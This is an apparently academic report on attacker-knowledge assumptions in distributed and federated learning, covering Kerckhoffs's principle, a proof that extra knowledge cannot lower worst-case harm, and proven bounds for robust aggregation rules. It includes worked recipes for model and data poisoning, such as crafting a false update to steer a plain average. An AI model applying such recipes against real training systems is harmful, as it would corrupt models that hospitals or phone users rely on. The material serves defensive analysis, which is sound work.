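# The full-knowledge attacker as the worst-case baseline in distributed learning

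## What an attacker on distributed learning can know

In distributed learning, many machines train one machine-learning model together, each using its own share of the data. This is useful when there is too much data for a single machine, or when the owners cannot or will not hand their data over, as with hospital records or the words people type on their phones. It also lets anyone who controls one of the machines influence the training.

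Researchers studying the security of distributed learning often assume an attacker who knows the whole system. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Design Secure and Resilient Distributed Support Vector Machines*, Zhang and Zhu (2018) assume that "the attacker knows the learner's data and algorithm and the network topology". The topology is the graph of which machines exchange messages with each other. They adopt this assumption as a worst case, based on Kerckhoffs's principle, a maxim from cryptography that the enemy knows the system. Few attackers on a working system could know so much, which raises the question of what a result against such an attacker tells us about a real system.

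### One round of training

In the most common arrangement, a central server coordinates machines called workers, which do the training. (Papers on federated learning call them clients; papers on peer-to-peer networks call them nodes.) *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical round. The server picks some workers and sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters. Each worker adjusts the parameters to fit its own data a little better, usually by gradient descent, which nudges every parameter in the direction that reduces the error. The worker then sends back the change, called its update, but keeps its raw data. The server combines the updates with an aggregation rule, uses the result to adjust the model and starts another round.

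In symbols, if the model at round t is θₜ and worker k ends its training at θₖ, its update is uₖ = θₖ − θₜ. The server then sets

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η · A(u₁, …, uₙ),

where A is the aggregation rule and η is a step size. The simplest rule is the average. A single worker can drag an average as far as it likes by sending a large enough false update, which is why researchers have proposed so many sturdier rules.

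Without a server, each worker trains on its own data and then swaps models with its neighbours. There is no longer one global model, only local ones that gradually come to agree. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, write the exchange as

θᵢ⁺ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ θⱼ,

where the sum runs over worker i and its neighbours. In their version two neighbours give each other's models the weight 1/(1 + d), d being the number of links of the better-connected of the two, and each worker keeps the remaining weight for its own model. Take three workers in a line, A–B–C. B has two links, so A gives B's model a weight of one third. C's model reaches A only in the next round, by way of B, and with a weight of one ninth. If C sends something false, A gets it late and diluted. A server removes this effect, because it puts every worker one step away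 from every other.

Zhang and Zhu study a network without a server. Each node fits a support vector machine, a classifier that here separates two classes with a straight boundary, and the algorithm forces neighbouring nodes to converge on the same boundary.

Federated learning, in the strict sense, has a server and leaves the data with their owners, but the term covers two very different situations. One is training across phones, as Google does for its Gboard keyboard. Avent and colleagues put the population at a million to ten billion devices, from which the server picks 50 to 5,000 per round for 500 to 10,000 rounds. Each phone will probably take part only once, and at least 5% of those picked drop out before they finish. The other is training among 2 to 100 institutions, such as banks or hospitals, which are almost always available and can take part in every round. An attacker inside one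 hospital therefore sees the model develop from start to finish and controls at least 1% of the workers. An attacker with one phone may see only one version of the model, and the phone's update is one of hundreds or thousands.

### Goal, knowledge and capability

Zhang and Zhu describe their attacker by its goal, knowledge and capability. The attacker aims to raise the learner's classification errors and has the full knowledge described above. It can alter the training data on the nodes it has taken over, within a budget that caps the total size of the changes. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) uses the same three categories for federated learning, and includes under capability both the attacker's access to a device and how often it can attack.

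It is important to separate an attacker's knowledge from its capability because the two can vary independently. An attacker that knows every detail of a system may control only one worker in a thousand, while another may control a third of the workers and know nothing beyond them. If a study gives its attacker both full knowledge and a third of the workers, and the model collapses, readers cannot tell from that result alone which assumption was responsible.

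The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes three attacker goals. An attack on availability makes the model useless to everyone. An attack on integrity makes it err in a way the attacker has chosen, for instance through a backdoor, a pattern that triggers a particular wrong answer. An attack on privacy extracts information about the training data: whether a given person's record was included (membership inference), what the records contained (reconstruction), or some property of the data as a whole (property inference). A privacy attacker does not have to break the protocol. *Threats to Federated Learning* (2020) separates participants who follow the protocol and only study what they receive from participants who alter, replay or delete messages. An attacker who already had all the data would have nothing left to extract, so "full knowledge" in a privacy study has to exclude at least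 the fact that the attacker is after.

*On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) defines the two main ways an attacker can damage the model. In data poisoning, a worker runs the prescribed algorithm correctly on corrupt data. A Byzantine worker may depart from the algorithm in any way, including by sending any list of numbers as its update. Sending a crafted update directly is update poisoning, which most papers call model poisoning. Byzantine behaviour includes data poisoning as a special case, because a Byzantine worker can send the same update that corrupt data would have produced.

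Poisoning data cannot reproduce every attack by a Byzantine worker, as Shejwalkar and colleagues show with a small example. Suppose part of a model outputs the larger of two numbers. The gradient with respect to either number is then 0 or 1, whatever the data. A Byzantine worker can send a gradient of 50 at that point, which no poisoned data set could produce.

The extra freedom may help an attacker less than the example suggests. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of learning problems and up to constant factors, no defence can guarantee a smaller training error against data poisoning than the best defences guarantee against Byzantine workers. However, *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) finds a gap between the two attacks in how well the model performs on data it has not seen.

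On a real device, an attacker who can do more also tends to know more. Someone who breaks into a phone to forge its updates can also read the model stored there, while someone who only feeds the phone false data cannot. Breaking in is expensive, and Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a realistic attacker could forge updates on at most about 0.01% of phones but poison the data on about 0.1%. The better-informed attacker is therefore likely to control fewer workers, but many studies assume that it controls more.

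### The parts of knowledge

**Data.** An attacker normally has the data on the workers it controls. It may also know what such data generally look like, or have a separate sample of similar data. For example, anyone attacking a keyboard model can find out how people type. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) gives the attacker every data sample in the system, including the other workers' records. Shejwalkar and colleagues exclude this for production systems as impractical, and it is hard to see who could have such access when the system is meant to keep the data on each worker.

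**Algorithm.** This term covers at least four things, of which the model is the easiest for an attacker to learn because the server sends it to the workers. *From Distributed Machine Learning To Federated Learning* (2020) concludes that most attacks in federated learning are white-box for this reason. The conclusion is somewhat weaker for phones, since only those picked for a round receive the latest parameters. The app also answers users with a different model from the one in training, so an outsider learns nothing about the model in training by querying the app.

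The aggregation rule runs on the server, where workers cannot see it, but Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) point out in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* that a company might publish it to earn trust. *XFED* (2026) divides attacks into those that work without knowing the rule and those that exploit it. A tailored attack is one that a researcher designs against the particular defence under test, and designing it requires knowledge of the rule more than any other knowledge.

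The attacker can also know the settings, such as the step size, the number of workers, and the number of bad workers that the rule can tolerate. Finally, it can know the server's random choices. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the random bits the server generates, which rules out some defences. For example, a server might try to avoid false updates by averaging a random selection of those it receives, but this gives no protection if the attacker knows which updates will be selected. In practice, hardly anyone outside the server could know this in advance.

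**Topology.** With a server, there is little to know because the graph is a star. In a peer-to-peer network, even honest participants may not know the whole graph. In *Dynamic Topology Optimization for Non-IID Data in Decentralized Learning* (2026), nodes start out knowing only their own neighbours and learn of others through them. *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* (2026) uses a local view that is good enough to work with instead of trying to discover the whole graph exactly, because the links change and Byzantine nodes may lie about them.

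An attacker with several nodes can gather evidence about the network graph instead of guessing. In *DBA-DFL* (2025), each malicious node plants its own signature image in the shared training, and the others estimate how far away it is from how strongly the signature comes through. Gabrielli and Tolomei assume that the attacker knows the graph, so that the system's safety does not rest on secrecy, and leave open how it would find out. Their attacker also chooses which nodes to corrupt. This is a capability rather than knowledge, but much of the value of knowing the graph depends on it. In *Topology-Dependent Privacy Bound For Decentralized Federated Learning* (2023), for example, the attacker uses its knowledge of the graph to corrupt the pivotal nodes first.

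Many attacks depend on knowing the other workers' current updates, which Zhang and Zhu's three-part list does not mention. The A Little Is Enough attack, for example, takes the average of the honest updates and shifts each parameter by a small multiple of their standard deviation, so that the false update looks like an ordinary one. To do that exactly, the attacker needs to see the honest workers' updates for that round before it sends its own.

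An attacker who knows the workers' data and the algorithm may still not know their updates. In most modern training, each worker computes its update on a random batch of its data, so the attacker would also need to know which batch was drawn. An attacker may also see the updates without ever seeing the data.

The server is the obvious party in that position. It receives each worker's update in every round, as *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022) notes, unless a cryptographic protocol lets it see only the total. But studies of poisoning generally assume the server is honest. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) assumes a reliable server and instead lets the Byzantine workers see the vectors that honest workers propose, though workers in a real federated system do not see each other's vectors.

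If the server averages the updates, a worker that sees two successive models can still recover the sum of the other workers' updates. It subtracts one model from the other, divides by the learning rate η, multiplies by the number of workers n, and takes away its own update. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) builds an attack on this kind of inference, using the previous round's sum to forecast the current one. The sum comes a round late and does not reveal the individual updates or their spread. The calculation is easy for an institution that takes part in every round but impossible for a phone that the server picks only once.

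Peers see more because their neighbours send them models directly. According to *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* (2022), a user with enough connections can see as much as a federated server, so a network without a server may contain several such observers, while a federated system has at most one.

### Full, partial and no knowledge

Fang and colleagues define a full-knowledge attacker as one that has the training data and local model of every worker, and a partial-knowledge attacker as one that has them only for the workers it controls. They treat knowledge of the aggregation rule separately and test attacks with and without it. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, define four attackers by whether each knows the honest workers' current updates and whether it knows the aggregation rule. They grant that the attacker who knows both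 has "limited practical significance". The attacker who knows only the rule trains on its own workers' clean data and uses the resulting updates in place of the honest ones it cannot see. This substitute should work best when the workers' data are similar.

Outside such grids, the usual labels are "omniscient" and "white-box", and what they cover varies widely. The table lists what several works explicitly grant their best-informed attacker.

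| Work | Others' data | Others' current updates | Aggregation rule | Random choices | Topology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Zhu | yes | not listed | yes, as part of the algorithm | not listed | yes |
| Chen and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | yes, the server's | star |
| Fang and colleagues | yes | yes | tested both ways | not listed | star |
| Shejwalkar and Houmansadr | not listed | yes | yes | not listed | star |
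| Gabrielli and Tolomei | not listed | not listed | plain averaging | not listed | yes |

*Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) considers learning without a server and assumes an omniscient attacker that knows the honest nodes' updates, how those nodes aggregate, and which nodes the algorithm selects in each round.

"White-box" is the label most easily misread. NIST uses it for full knowledge of the system, including the training data. Shejwalkar and colleagues use it for access to the global model's parameters and outputs. Any compromised phone has that access whenever the server selects it, and in this report such a phone counts as a partial-knowledge attacker.

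Even attackers described as weak have some information about the system. The "no-box" attacker of Shejwalkar and colleagues cannot see the model's parameters or outputs, but it knows the server's aggregation rule. The "agnostic" attacker of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr knows neither the rule nor the honest updates, and they call it the weakest possible in federated learning. It still has access to the global model in every round, which they count as a capability rather than as knowledge.

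## The case for assuming the attacker knows everything

Zhang and Zhu justify their full-knowledge attacker with Kerckhoffs's principle, which comes from nineteenth-century military cryptography and assumes that the enemy knows the system but not the key. A learner's training data could arguably count as part of the system or as something more like a key. A mathematical argument also supports the full-knowledge attacker, whichever view is right. All else being equal, learning more can never reduce the damage an attacker's best possible attack would do.

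### From army ciphers to machine learning

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs set six requirements for ciphers that an army's commanders would use among themselves indefinitely. The second is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The third is that the correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like.

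Kerckhoffs had a practical reason for this. By "secret" he meant the material parts of a system, such as tables, code books and machines, and he expressly excluded the key. If many officers carry the same code book, the enemy may capture it in any engagement, even if every officer is loyal. He recalls that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the French commander Suchet's cipher and used it to help his side retake two towns. Kerckhoffs wanted the war ministry to accept only methods that its schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could freely copy. He thought it essential that an army could change its keys, but warned against relying on this in a long campaign.

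Claude Shannon gave the idea a mathematical form in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He defined a secrecy system as a set of reversible transformations, one for each key, and the probability that the sender picks each key. The enemy knows the set and the probabilities, but not which key the sender picked. A system with only one key has no secrecy, because the enemy then knows as much as the intended reader.

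Shannon expected readers to object that real codebreakers often do not know which system they face. He replied that his definition already allows for this, since a codebreaker who is unsure which of three ciphers the sender used can treat the choice of cipher as part of the key. He called the assumption that the enemy knows the system "pessimistic and hence safe", and realistic in the long run because designers must expect their system to be found out eventually. He also noted that it specifies exactly what the opponent knows, as game theory does when it assumes that the opponent finds out one's strategy. This helps researchers compare results, which is hard when attackers have different degrees of partial knowledge. Full knowledge should be a single case, although security papers disagree about what it includes.

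In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply the principle to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters so that a trained model misclassifies them. They argue that researchers should assume the attacker knows everything about how a defence works. They would let the defender keep a small secret, provided that it is easy to replace after a leak and that an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers that the defence draws afresh for each input meet both conditions, but a single random vector that it adds to every output does not, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

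*A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion from computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that the design of a security mechanism should not be secret. It finds that hiding a learning system's design adds little security, partly because the system's answers reveal information about that design. For instance, some defences obscure the gradients that attackers use to find adversarial examples, but Carlini and colleagues cite work in which attackers recovered the gradients by querying the model.

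### Are the training data part of the system?

The algorithm clearly belongs to what Kerckhoffs and Shannon called the system, and the topology arguably does too. Training data are harder to classify because, like a key, they differ from one deployment to the next and their owners keep them private. Federated learning exists largely to protect that privacy. If the data are treated like a key, Kerckhoffs's principle justifies assuming that the attacker knows the algorithm and perhaps the topology, and Zhang and Zhu go beyond it when they add the data. They support their assumption by noting that machine-learning tools are often open source and that an attacker can easily learn the algorithm and the topology, but they do not mention the data there.

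*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) avoids the problem by listing the training data as a separate item of knowledge, alongside the features, the learning algorithm, the trained parameters and any feedback from the classifier, so researchers have to decide what to assume about each one. The paper recommends "realistic and minimal assumptions" about what a defender can keep fully secret.

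However, training data make a poor key. A hospital cannot replace its patients' medical histories after they leak, so the data fail Carlini and colleagues' first condition. They may also fail the second, since privacy attacks extract information about training data from models. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, concludes from Kerckhoffs's second and third requirements that every secret is a potential point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and be able to replace them easily. By that standard, a defence that is safe only while the data stay private is badly designed, even if the data are private today.

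Kerckhoffs's reason supports only part of this case. One lost code book exposed a whole army's correspondence, while one stolen phone exposes one person's data. His reasoning therefore makes it sensible to assume that some of the data will leak, but it gives much less reason to assume that one attacker will hold all the data.

A designer can also choose what to keep secret. In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018), the attacker knows the architecture, has the training and test data, and can observe the classifier's output for any input, but lacks only a secret key to one block of the classifier. This approach treats the data as part of the system and adds a separate key that the defender can change. In distributed learning, the nearest equivalent to that key is the new random choices the server makes each round. Chen, Su and Xu assume an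 attacker who knows even those choices, which is a harsher assumption than any Kerckhoffs proposed.

Another reply is that attackers can get the data in practice. Zhang and Zhu (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Design of Secure and Resilient Distributed Support Vector Machines with Adversaries*, claim that an attacker can easily obtain complete knowledge by capturing nodes or by releasing a computer worm that spreads between neighbouring nodes. But a worm that can read the data on every node could probably alter them too, which would give the attacker control of the whole network. Zhang and Zhu's attacker alters data on only some of the nodes. Their model better fits someone who can read widely but change little, such as an employee with access to records or a thief with a stolen backup.

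*Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of defences, is more sceptical. It argues that an attacker could have complete knowledge of a non-public defence only by working with a well-placed insider, and that even an insider cannot predict fresh randomness. It also rejects as specious the argument that a detector must catch nearly every attack because any successful one could have the worst possible consequences. Carlini and colleagues, by contrast, see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence.

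These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions. The review is about what a defender should realistically expect, while Carlini and colleagues ask whether a proposed defence works at all. They accept that protecting a particular spam filter from outsiders requires a different evaluation from measuring the worst case of a self-driving car's vision system. So the historical argument is strong for assuming that the attacker knows a learning system's design, but weaker for assuming that they know its data. How realistic it is to give the attacker all the data depends on the deployment.

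### Why more knowledge cannot reduce the worst case

The mathematical argument holds even if a full-knowledge attacker is unrealistic, because it depends only on the assumption that an attacker can ignore information it does not need.

Fix the attacker's goal, its capability and the defence. Let ω stand for everything that an attacker might or might not know, such as the data, the honest updates and the random choices. The attacker observes some part of this, written O(ω). Its strategy σ is a rule that turns what it observes into an action, and its capability limits it to a certain set of actions. If action a causes harm H(ω, a) when the situation is ω, then the most harm that the attacker can expect to cause is

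V(O) = max over σ of E[H(ω, σ(O(ω)))],

where E is the average over possible situations. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* uses the same logic when it assumes a rational attacker and derives the best attack from the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability.

Now take a second attacker that observes O′(ω), which includes everything in O(ω) and possibly more. It can work out what the first attacker sees by discarding the surplus, so O(ω) = g(O′(ω)) for some function g. Let σ* be the first attacker's best strategy. The second attacker can follow the strategy σ*(g(O′(ω))), which means acting exactly as the first attacker would. It then takes the same action in every situation and causes the same harm. Its own best strategy must do at least as well, so

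V(O′) ≥ V(O).

An attacker with full knowledge observes the full situation ω and can pick the most harmful action for it, so its expected harm is E[maxₐ H(ω, a)]. A less informed attacker cannot do more harm in any situation, even by luck, because the maximum is taken over all possible actions, including the one the less informed attacker sends.

The proof also works for attacks that last many rounds. A strategy is then a rule for choosing each round's action based on everything the attacker has seen so far, and the better-informed attacker can still copy it. If harm has no maximum because the attacker can always do more, the proof uses the least upper bound instead. The two sides of the inequality can be equal, so the extra knowledge may not let the attacker do any more harm.

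### When the argument does not apply

The proof compares the best possible attacks, which researchers seldom have. Fang and colleagues, for instance, attack Krum, an aggregation rule that adopts the one update closest to most of the others. Even with full knowledge, they cannot search every possible false update, so they consider only updates that push the previous model directly against its expected direction of change, and have the other compromised workers send near-copies in support. They acknowledge that this may be suboptimal. A well-informed attacker with a crude method can do less harm than a poorly informed one with a better method, and some published defences have looked strong because the attacks on them were weak.

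The proof also requires the two attackers to have the same capability. In a network of phones they often would not, since the better-informed attacker is likely to control fewer devices. An attacker with full knowledge and one phone cannot copy what an ignorant attacker does with ten, so the proof does not show which of them is more dangerous.

The attack has to maximise the harm of interest. Fang and colleagues also attack the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest. Their full-knowledge attack on it is theoretically optimal only for pushing the model as far backwards as possible in a single round. They report the error on test data after 500 to 2,000 rounds, and repeating the best single-round push need not produce the worst final model. Zhang and Zhu's model has a similar gap. Their attacker is supposed to increase classification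 errors, but it maximises the learner's training objective minus a penalty for each value it alters. The training objective includes a term for how widely the boundary separates the two classes, as well as penalties for errors on the training data.

Finally, the defence must stay the same. A server that expects a well-informed attacker might replace the average with a more robust rule, and this attacker might then do less harm than an ignorant one would do against the average. The inequality still holds if the server cares only about limiting harm and always picks the best rule from the same list, because the informed attacker does at least as much harm under every rule on it. But servers care about other things too. Fang and colleagues note that a trimmed mean that discards more values has a higher error when nobody is attacking, so a server may adopt it only if it fears a capable attacker.

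Studies can also make generous assumptions about the defender. Fang and colleagues assume that the server knows how many workers the attacker controls and sets its rule accordingly. Few real servers could know this, so both sides in their experiments know more than they normally would.

### Known attacks, the worst case and proven limits

Experiments and proofs put limits on damage from opposite sides:

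damage by a known attack ≤ true worst case ≤ proven upper bound.

A successful attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case damage. If an attack has raised the error to 30%, the worst case is at least 30%. An upper bound comes from a theorem stating that no attacker of a given capability can do more damage. Papers about defences often measure robustness instead, and a lower bound on robustness is an upper bound on damage.

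Carlini and colleagues explain that researchers can estimate average performance from a few hundred or thousand samples, but computing the worst case exactly is usually intractable. Random testing does not help much. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure. A determined attack is much more likely to find the flaw, but the flaw may still exist if the attack finds nothing.

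**An experiment with a full-knowledge attacker gives only the left-hand term.** Papers often claim that it gives more. *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* (2017), a study of malicious Flash files, says that attackers are unlikely to know a classifier's trained parameters, but that testing an attacker who does "provides an upper bound on the performance degradation". Fang and colleagues make a narrower claim, using full knowledge to estimate an "upper bound" on the threat from their own attacks.

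This usage is partly right, because the worst attack with full knowledge does at least as much harm as the worst attack with less. But an experiment measures one attack, and it establishes the worst case only if the researchers can show that no other attack does more harm. Otherwise someone may find a more harmful attack that uses the same knowledge or less.

It follows from the ordering and the earlier inequality that a proof that holds against full knowledge also holds against every less informed attacker of the same capability. Carlini and colleagues make the same point when they write that robustness to attackers who know the model implies robustness to those who do not, but not the reverse. Full knowledge is therefore the most demanding assumption for someone proving that a defence works. Attacks carry over in the opposite direction. If an attack succeeds with little knowledge, better-informed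 attackers can do at least as much damage. Full knowledge is the most lenient assumption for an attack, and if an attack succeeds only under that assumption, we cannot infer from it what a partial-knowledge attacker could do.

Such a proof is useful even when there is no attacker. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* notes that false updates may come from stalled processes or from biases in how the data are distributed across workers. If a limit holds whatever the Byzantine workers send, it also covers broken machines.

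### What knowledge adds to an attack on the average

The simplest aggregation rule shows how much the value of knowledge depends on the goal. Suppose that each update is a single number, and that nine honest workers send updates that sum to 9. A tenth worker is Byzantine and wants the average of all ten to be −1. The total must then be −10, so the attacker sends −19:

(9 − 19) / 10 = −1.

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* proves the general result for any rule that adds up the updates v₁, …, vₙ with fixed nonzero weights λ₁, …, λₙ. To make the outcome equal any chosen value U, worker n sends

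vₙ = (U − λ₁v₁ − … − λₙ₋₁vₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

In the example, every weight is 1/10 and U is −1, which again gives −19. The formula contains all the other workers' updates, so the attacker must know their weighted sum to hit the target exactly.

Now suppose the attacker knows only that the honest average lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The nine honest updates sum to between 7.2 and 10.8. If the attacker sends −19 as before, the final average lands between −1.18 and −0.82. That is within 0.18 of the target, and no other message guarantees a smaller error. For most purposes, an attacker that can forecast the honest average this well has little to gain from seeing every update.

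Not knowing the number of workers can hurt the attacker more than not knowing the exact updates. If there are actually twenty workers and the nineteen honest ones send updates that sum to 19, then sending −19 makes the average 0, which misses the attacker's target by 1.

An attacker that only wants to wreck the average needs no knowledge of the honest updates. It can send minus one million, which puts the average of the ten workers close to −100,000 unless the honest updates are enormous. A full-knowledge attacker can do no more harm, because the harm is unlimited in both cases.

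This is possible because of a capability, the freedom to send a number of any size. Suppose instead that the server clips every update to the range from −2 to 2. The attacker then lowers the average most by sending −2, which gives (9 − 2)/10 = 0.7. That is its best message whatever the honest workers send, so knowing their updates again doesn't help it lower the average. Knowledge becomes more useful when the server rejects updates that look unusual, because the attacker then has to judge how extreme its own update can be before it stands out.

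## Proven limits on the damage, whatever the attacker knows

To prove an upper bound on the damage an attacker can do under an aggregation rule, researchers fix the number of workers n and the number of Byzantine workers f, then show that the server's result stays within a certain distance of the right answer whatever those f workers send. This covers messages designed after studying every honest update, so the bound holds against a full-knowledge attacker. The proof limits the attacker's capability through f but makes no assumption about its knowledge.

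The attacker's knowledge needs more careful treatment when a proof concerns randomly drawn data. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018), workers keep the same data throughout training, and the Byzantine workers may know all of it. Over many rounds, such an attacker could steer the model towards parameter values at which the honest workers' data happen to be misleading. Yin and colleagues rule this out by proving that, with high probability, the combined gradient is accurate at all parameter values at once.

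### Krum, the median and the trimmed mean

Krum comes from *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. The server scores each update by summing its n − f − 2 smallest squared distances to the other updates. It then adopts the update with the lowest score and discards the rest.

If the score didn't leave out the largest distances, two Byzantine workers could defeat it together. One would send an enormous update, dragging the average of all the updates far away, and the other would send that average, which always has the smallest total squared distance to the rest.

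Krum's guarantee requires n > 2f + 2, so with 20 workers it tolerates up to 8 Byzantine ones. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) changes one step of the procedure and extends the guarantee to any f below n/2. No rule can tolerate n/2 or more Byzantine workers, because it would have no way to tell which group is honest.

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. The server sorts the n values it received for that parameter and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two. As long as fewer than half of the workers are Byzantine, the result lies between two honest values.

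The trimmed mean drops the same share of values from each end of the sorted list and averages the rest. That share must be at least the share of Byzantine workers and less than half. With the median, unlike Krum, the server does not need to know f, which *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) counts as an advantage.

Suppose four honest workers send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, which average 1.1, and a fifth worker sends −19. The plain average of all five is −2.92. Krum picks 1.0, the median is also 1.0, and the trimmed mean is about 0.97 after dropping −19 and 1.5. Sending minus one million instead changes none of these three results. An attacker who sees the honest updates can do better against Krum by sending 0.8, which Krum then picks because two workers agree exactly. Even then, the attacker cannot push the result outside the range of the honest values.

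On average, the update Krum chooses provably points in roughly the same direction as the true gradient if that gradient is several times longer than the typical noise in one worker's estimate. For 20 workers, of whom 4 are Byzantine, the formula in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* gives a factor of about 9.5. Workers can halve the noise by quadrupling their batch size. But the gradient shrinks towards zero as the model approaches its best parameters, so the guarantee stops applying late in training unless the batches keep growing.

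### How far a rule can miss the honest average

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, describe the quality of a rule by a single number, κ. Let S be any set of n − f workers and let x̄ be the average of their updates. A rule A has robustness κ if

‖A(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (average over i in S of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²)

for every possible list of updates and every such set S. The left side is the squared error of the rule if S contains the honest workers, and the right side is κ times the variance of their updates. The condition has to hold for every S because the server does not know which workers are honest. If all the honest workers send the same update, the variance is zero and the rule must return exactly that update.

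Allouah and colleagues show that no rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). With 20 workers, this limit is one third when 4 are Byzantine and 4.5 when 9 are. The square root of the limit gives the error in standard deviations of the honest updates, so any rule's result can miss the honest average by at least 0.58 standard deviations with 4 Byzantine workers and 2.1 with 9.

A small example gives the same limit. Suppose 16 workers send 0 and 4 send 1. If the 16 are the honest ones, they agree exactly, so the rule has to return 0. But the honest workers could instead be the 4 that sent 1 and 12 of those that sent 0, with the 4 Byzantine workers copying the majority. The honest average is then 0.25 and the variance is 3/16. The server receives the same 20 numbers in both cases, so any rule that returns 0 in the first also returns 0 in the second, where its squared error is 1/16, one third of the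 variance.

The proven guarantees for known rules fall well short of this limit. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) gives proven values of κ with their constants, which the table applies to 20 workers. The version of Krum in the table tolerates any f below n/2.

| Rule | Proven κ | f = 4 | f = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for any rule | f/(n − 2f) | 0.33 | 4.5 |
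| Trimmed mean | 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² | 2.7 | 149 |
| Median | 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)² | 7.1 | 121 |
| Krum | 6(n − f)/(n − 2f) | 8 | 33 |
| Krum after mixing | 56f/(n − 2f) | 19 | 252 |

The proven bound on κ stays above 4 for the median and above 6 for Krum, however few workers are Byzantine. Allouah and colleagues fix this with nearest neighbour mixing. Before applying a rule, the server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, including itself. The bound then shrinks to zero as f does, and it has the same form as the limit.

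However, the constant of 56 cancels the benefit in a small group. With 20 workers and f = 4, the proven bound is worse with mixing than without it. Mixing gives a better bound than Krum alone only when fewer than about one worker in ten is Byzantine. These worst-case bounds need not predict how the rules perform in practice. In tests on images, Allouah and colleagues found that mixing clearly improved on earlier defences.

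### Error when all workers draw on the same data

Yin and colleagues ask how close the final model comes to the best possible one. In their setting n workers hold s data points each, all drawn from the same source, and α is the share of Byzantine workers. (Their paper writes m for the number of workers and n for the data points on each.) For strongly convex problems, where the error is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, the distance between the learned parameters and the best ones is of the order of

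α/√s + 1/√(sn) for the trimmed mean, and

α/√s + 1/√(sn) + 1/s for the median.

The term 1/√(sn) is ordinary sampling error, which would remain even if every worker were honest, and it falls as the total amount of data grows. The term α/√s is the damage done by the Byzantine workers. It depends on how much data each worker has, because honest workers with little data disagree more, which makes false updates harder to distinguish from honest ones. The median has an extra 1/s term because the median of a lopsided set of values differs from its average.

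Suppose a million data points are split evenly among workers, a tenth of whom are Byzantine. If the workers are 100 institutions with 10,000 points each, the Byzantine and sampling terms are both 0.001, so the attack roughly doubles the error. If they are 10,000 phones with 100 points each, the sampling term is still 0.001, but the Byzantine term rises to 0.01, and recruiting more phones does not reduce it.

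Yin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can beat α/√s + 1/√(sn), ignoring constants, logarithms and the effect of the number of parameters, d. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the rates of Yin and colleagues can be worse than the best possible by a factor of √d, which is 1,000 for a model with a million parameters.

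The theorem for the median also has a condition that most real systems would not meet. A term of the form √(d · log(…)/(n(1 − α))) must be less than one half, so even if the logarithm is only 1, there must be more than four times as many workers as parameters. Yin and colleagues' own experiment on handwritten digits had 40 workers and a model with nearly 8,000 parameters, so the theorem does not apply to it. The median still resisted the particular attack they used, in which 5% of the workers trained on false labels. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% with plain averaging but only to 87.2% with the median.

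### Why differences between honest workers set a floor

In these calculations, honest workers disagree only because each has a limited sample, so their disagreement shrinks with more data. More data does not remove heterogeneity, meaning real differences between the workers' data. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, consider a worker whose update looks nothing like the others. The server cannot tell whether this worker is Byzantine or holds rare data that the model needs, as a hospital that treats an unusual disease might.

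Let δ be the share of Byzantine workers and let ζ² be the average squared difference between an honest worker's gradient and the honest average. For any algorithm, there are provably problems on which the squared gradient at the final model is at least a constant times δζ², whereas at the best model it would be zero. Neither longer training nor a better way of combining the workers' updates removes this limit.

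*Fixing by Mixing* gives an upper bound to go with this floor. After T rounds in which the honest workers use all their data, the squared honest gradient at the model the server selects is at most

4κG² + 4L · D/T,

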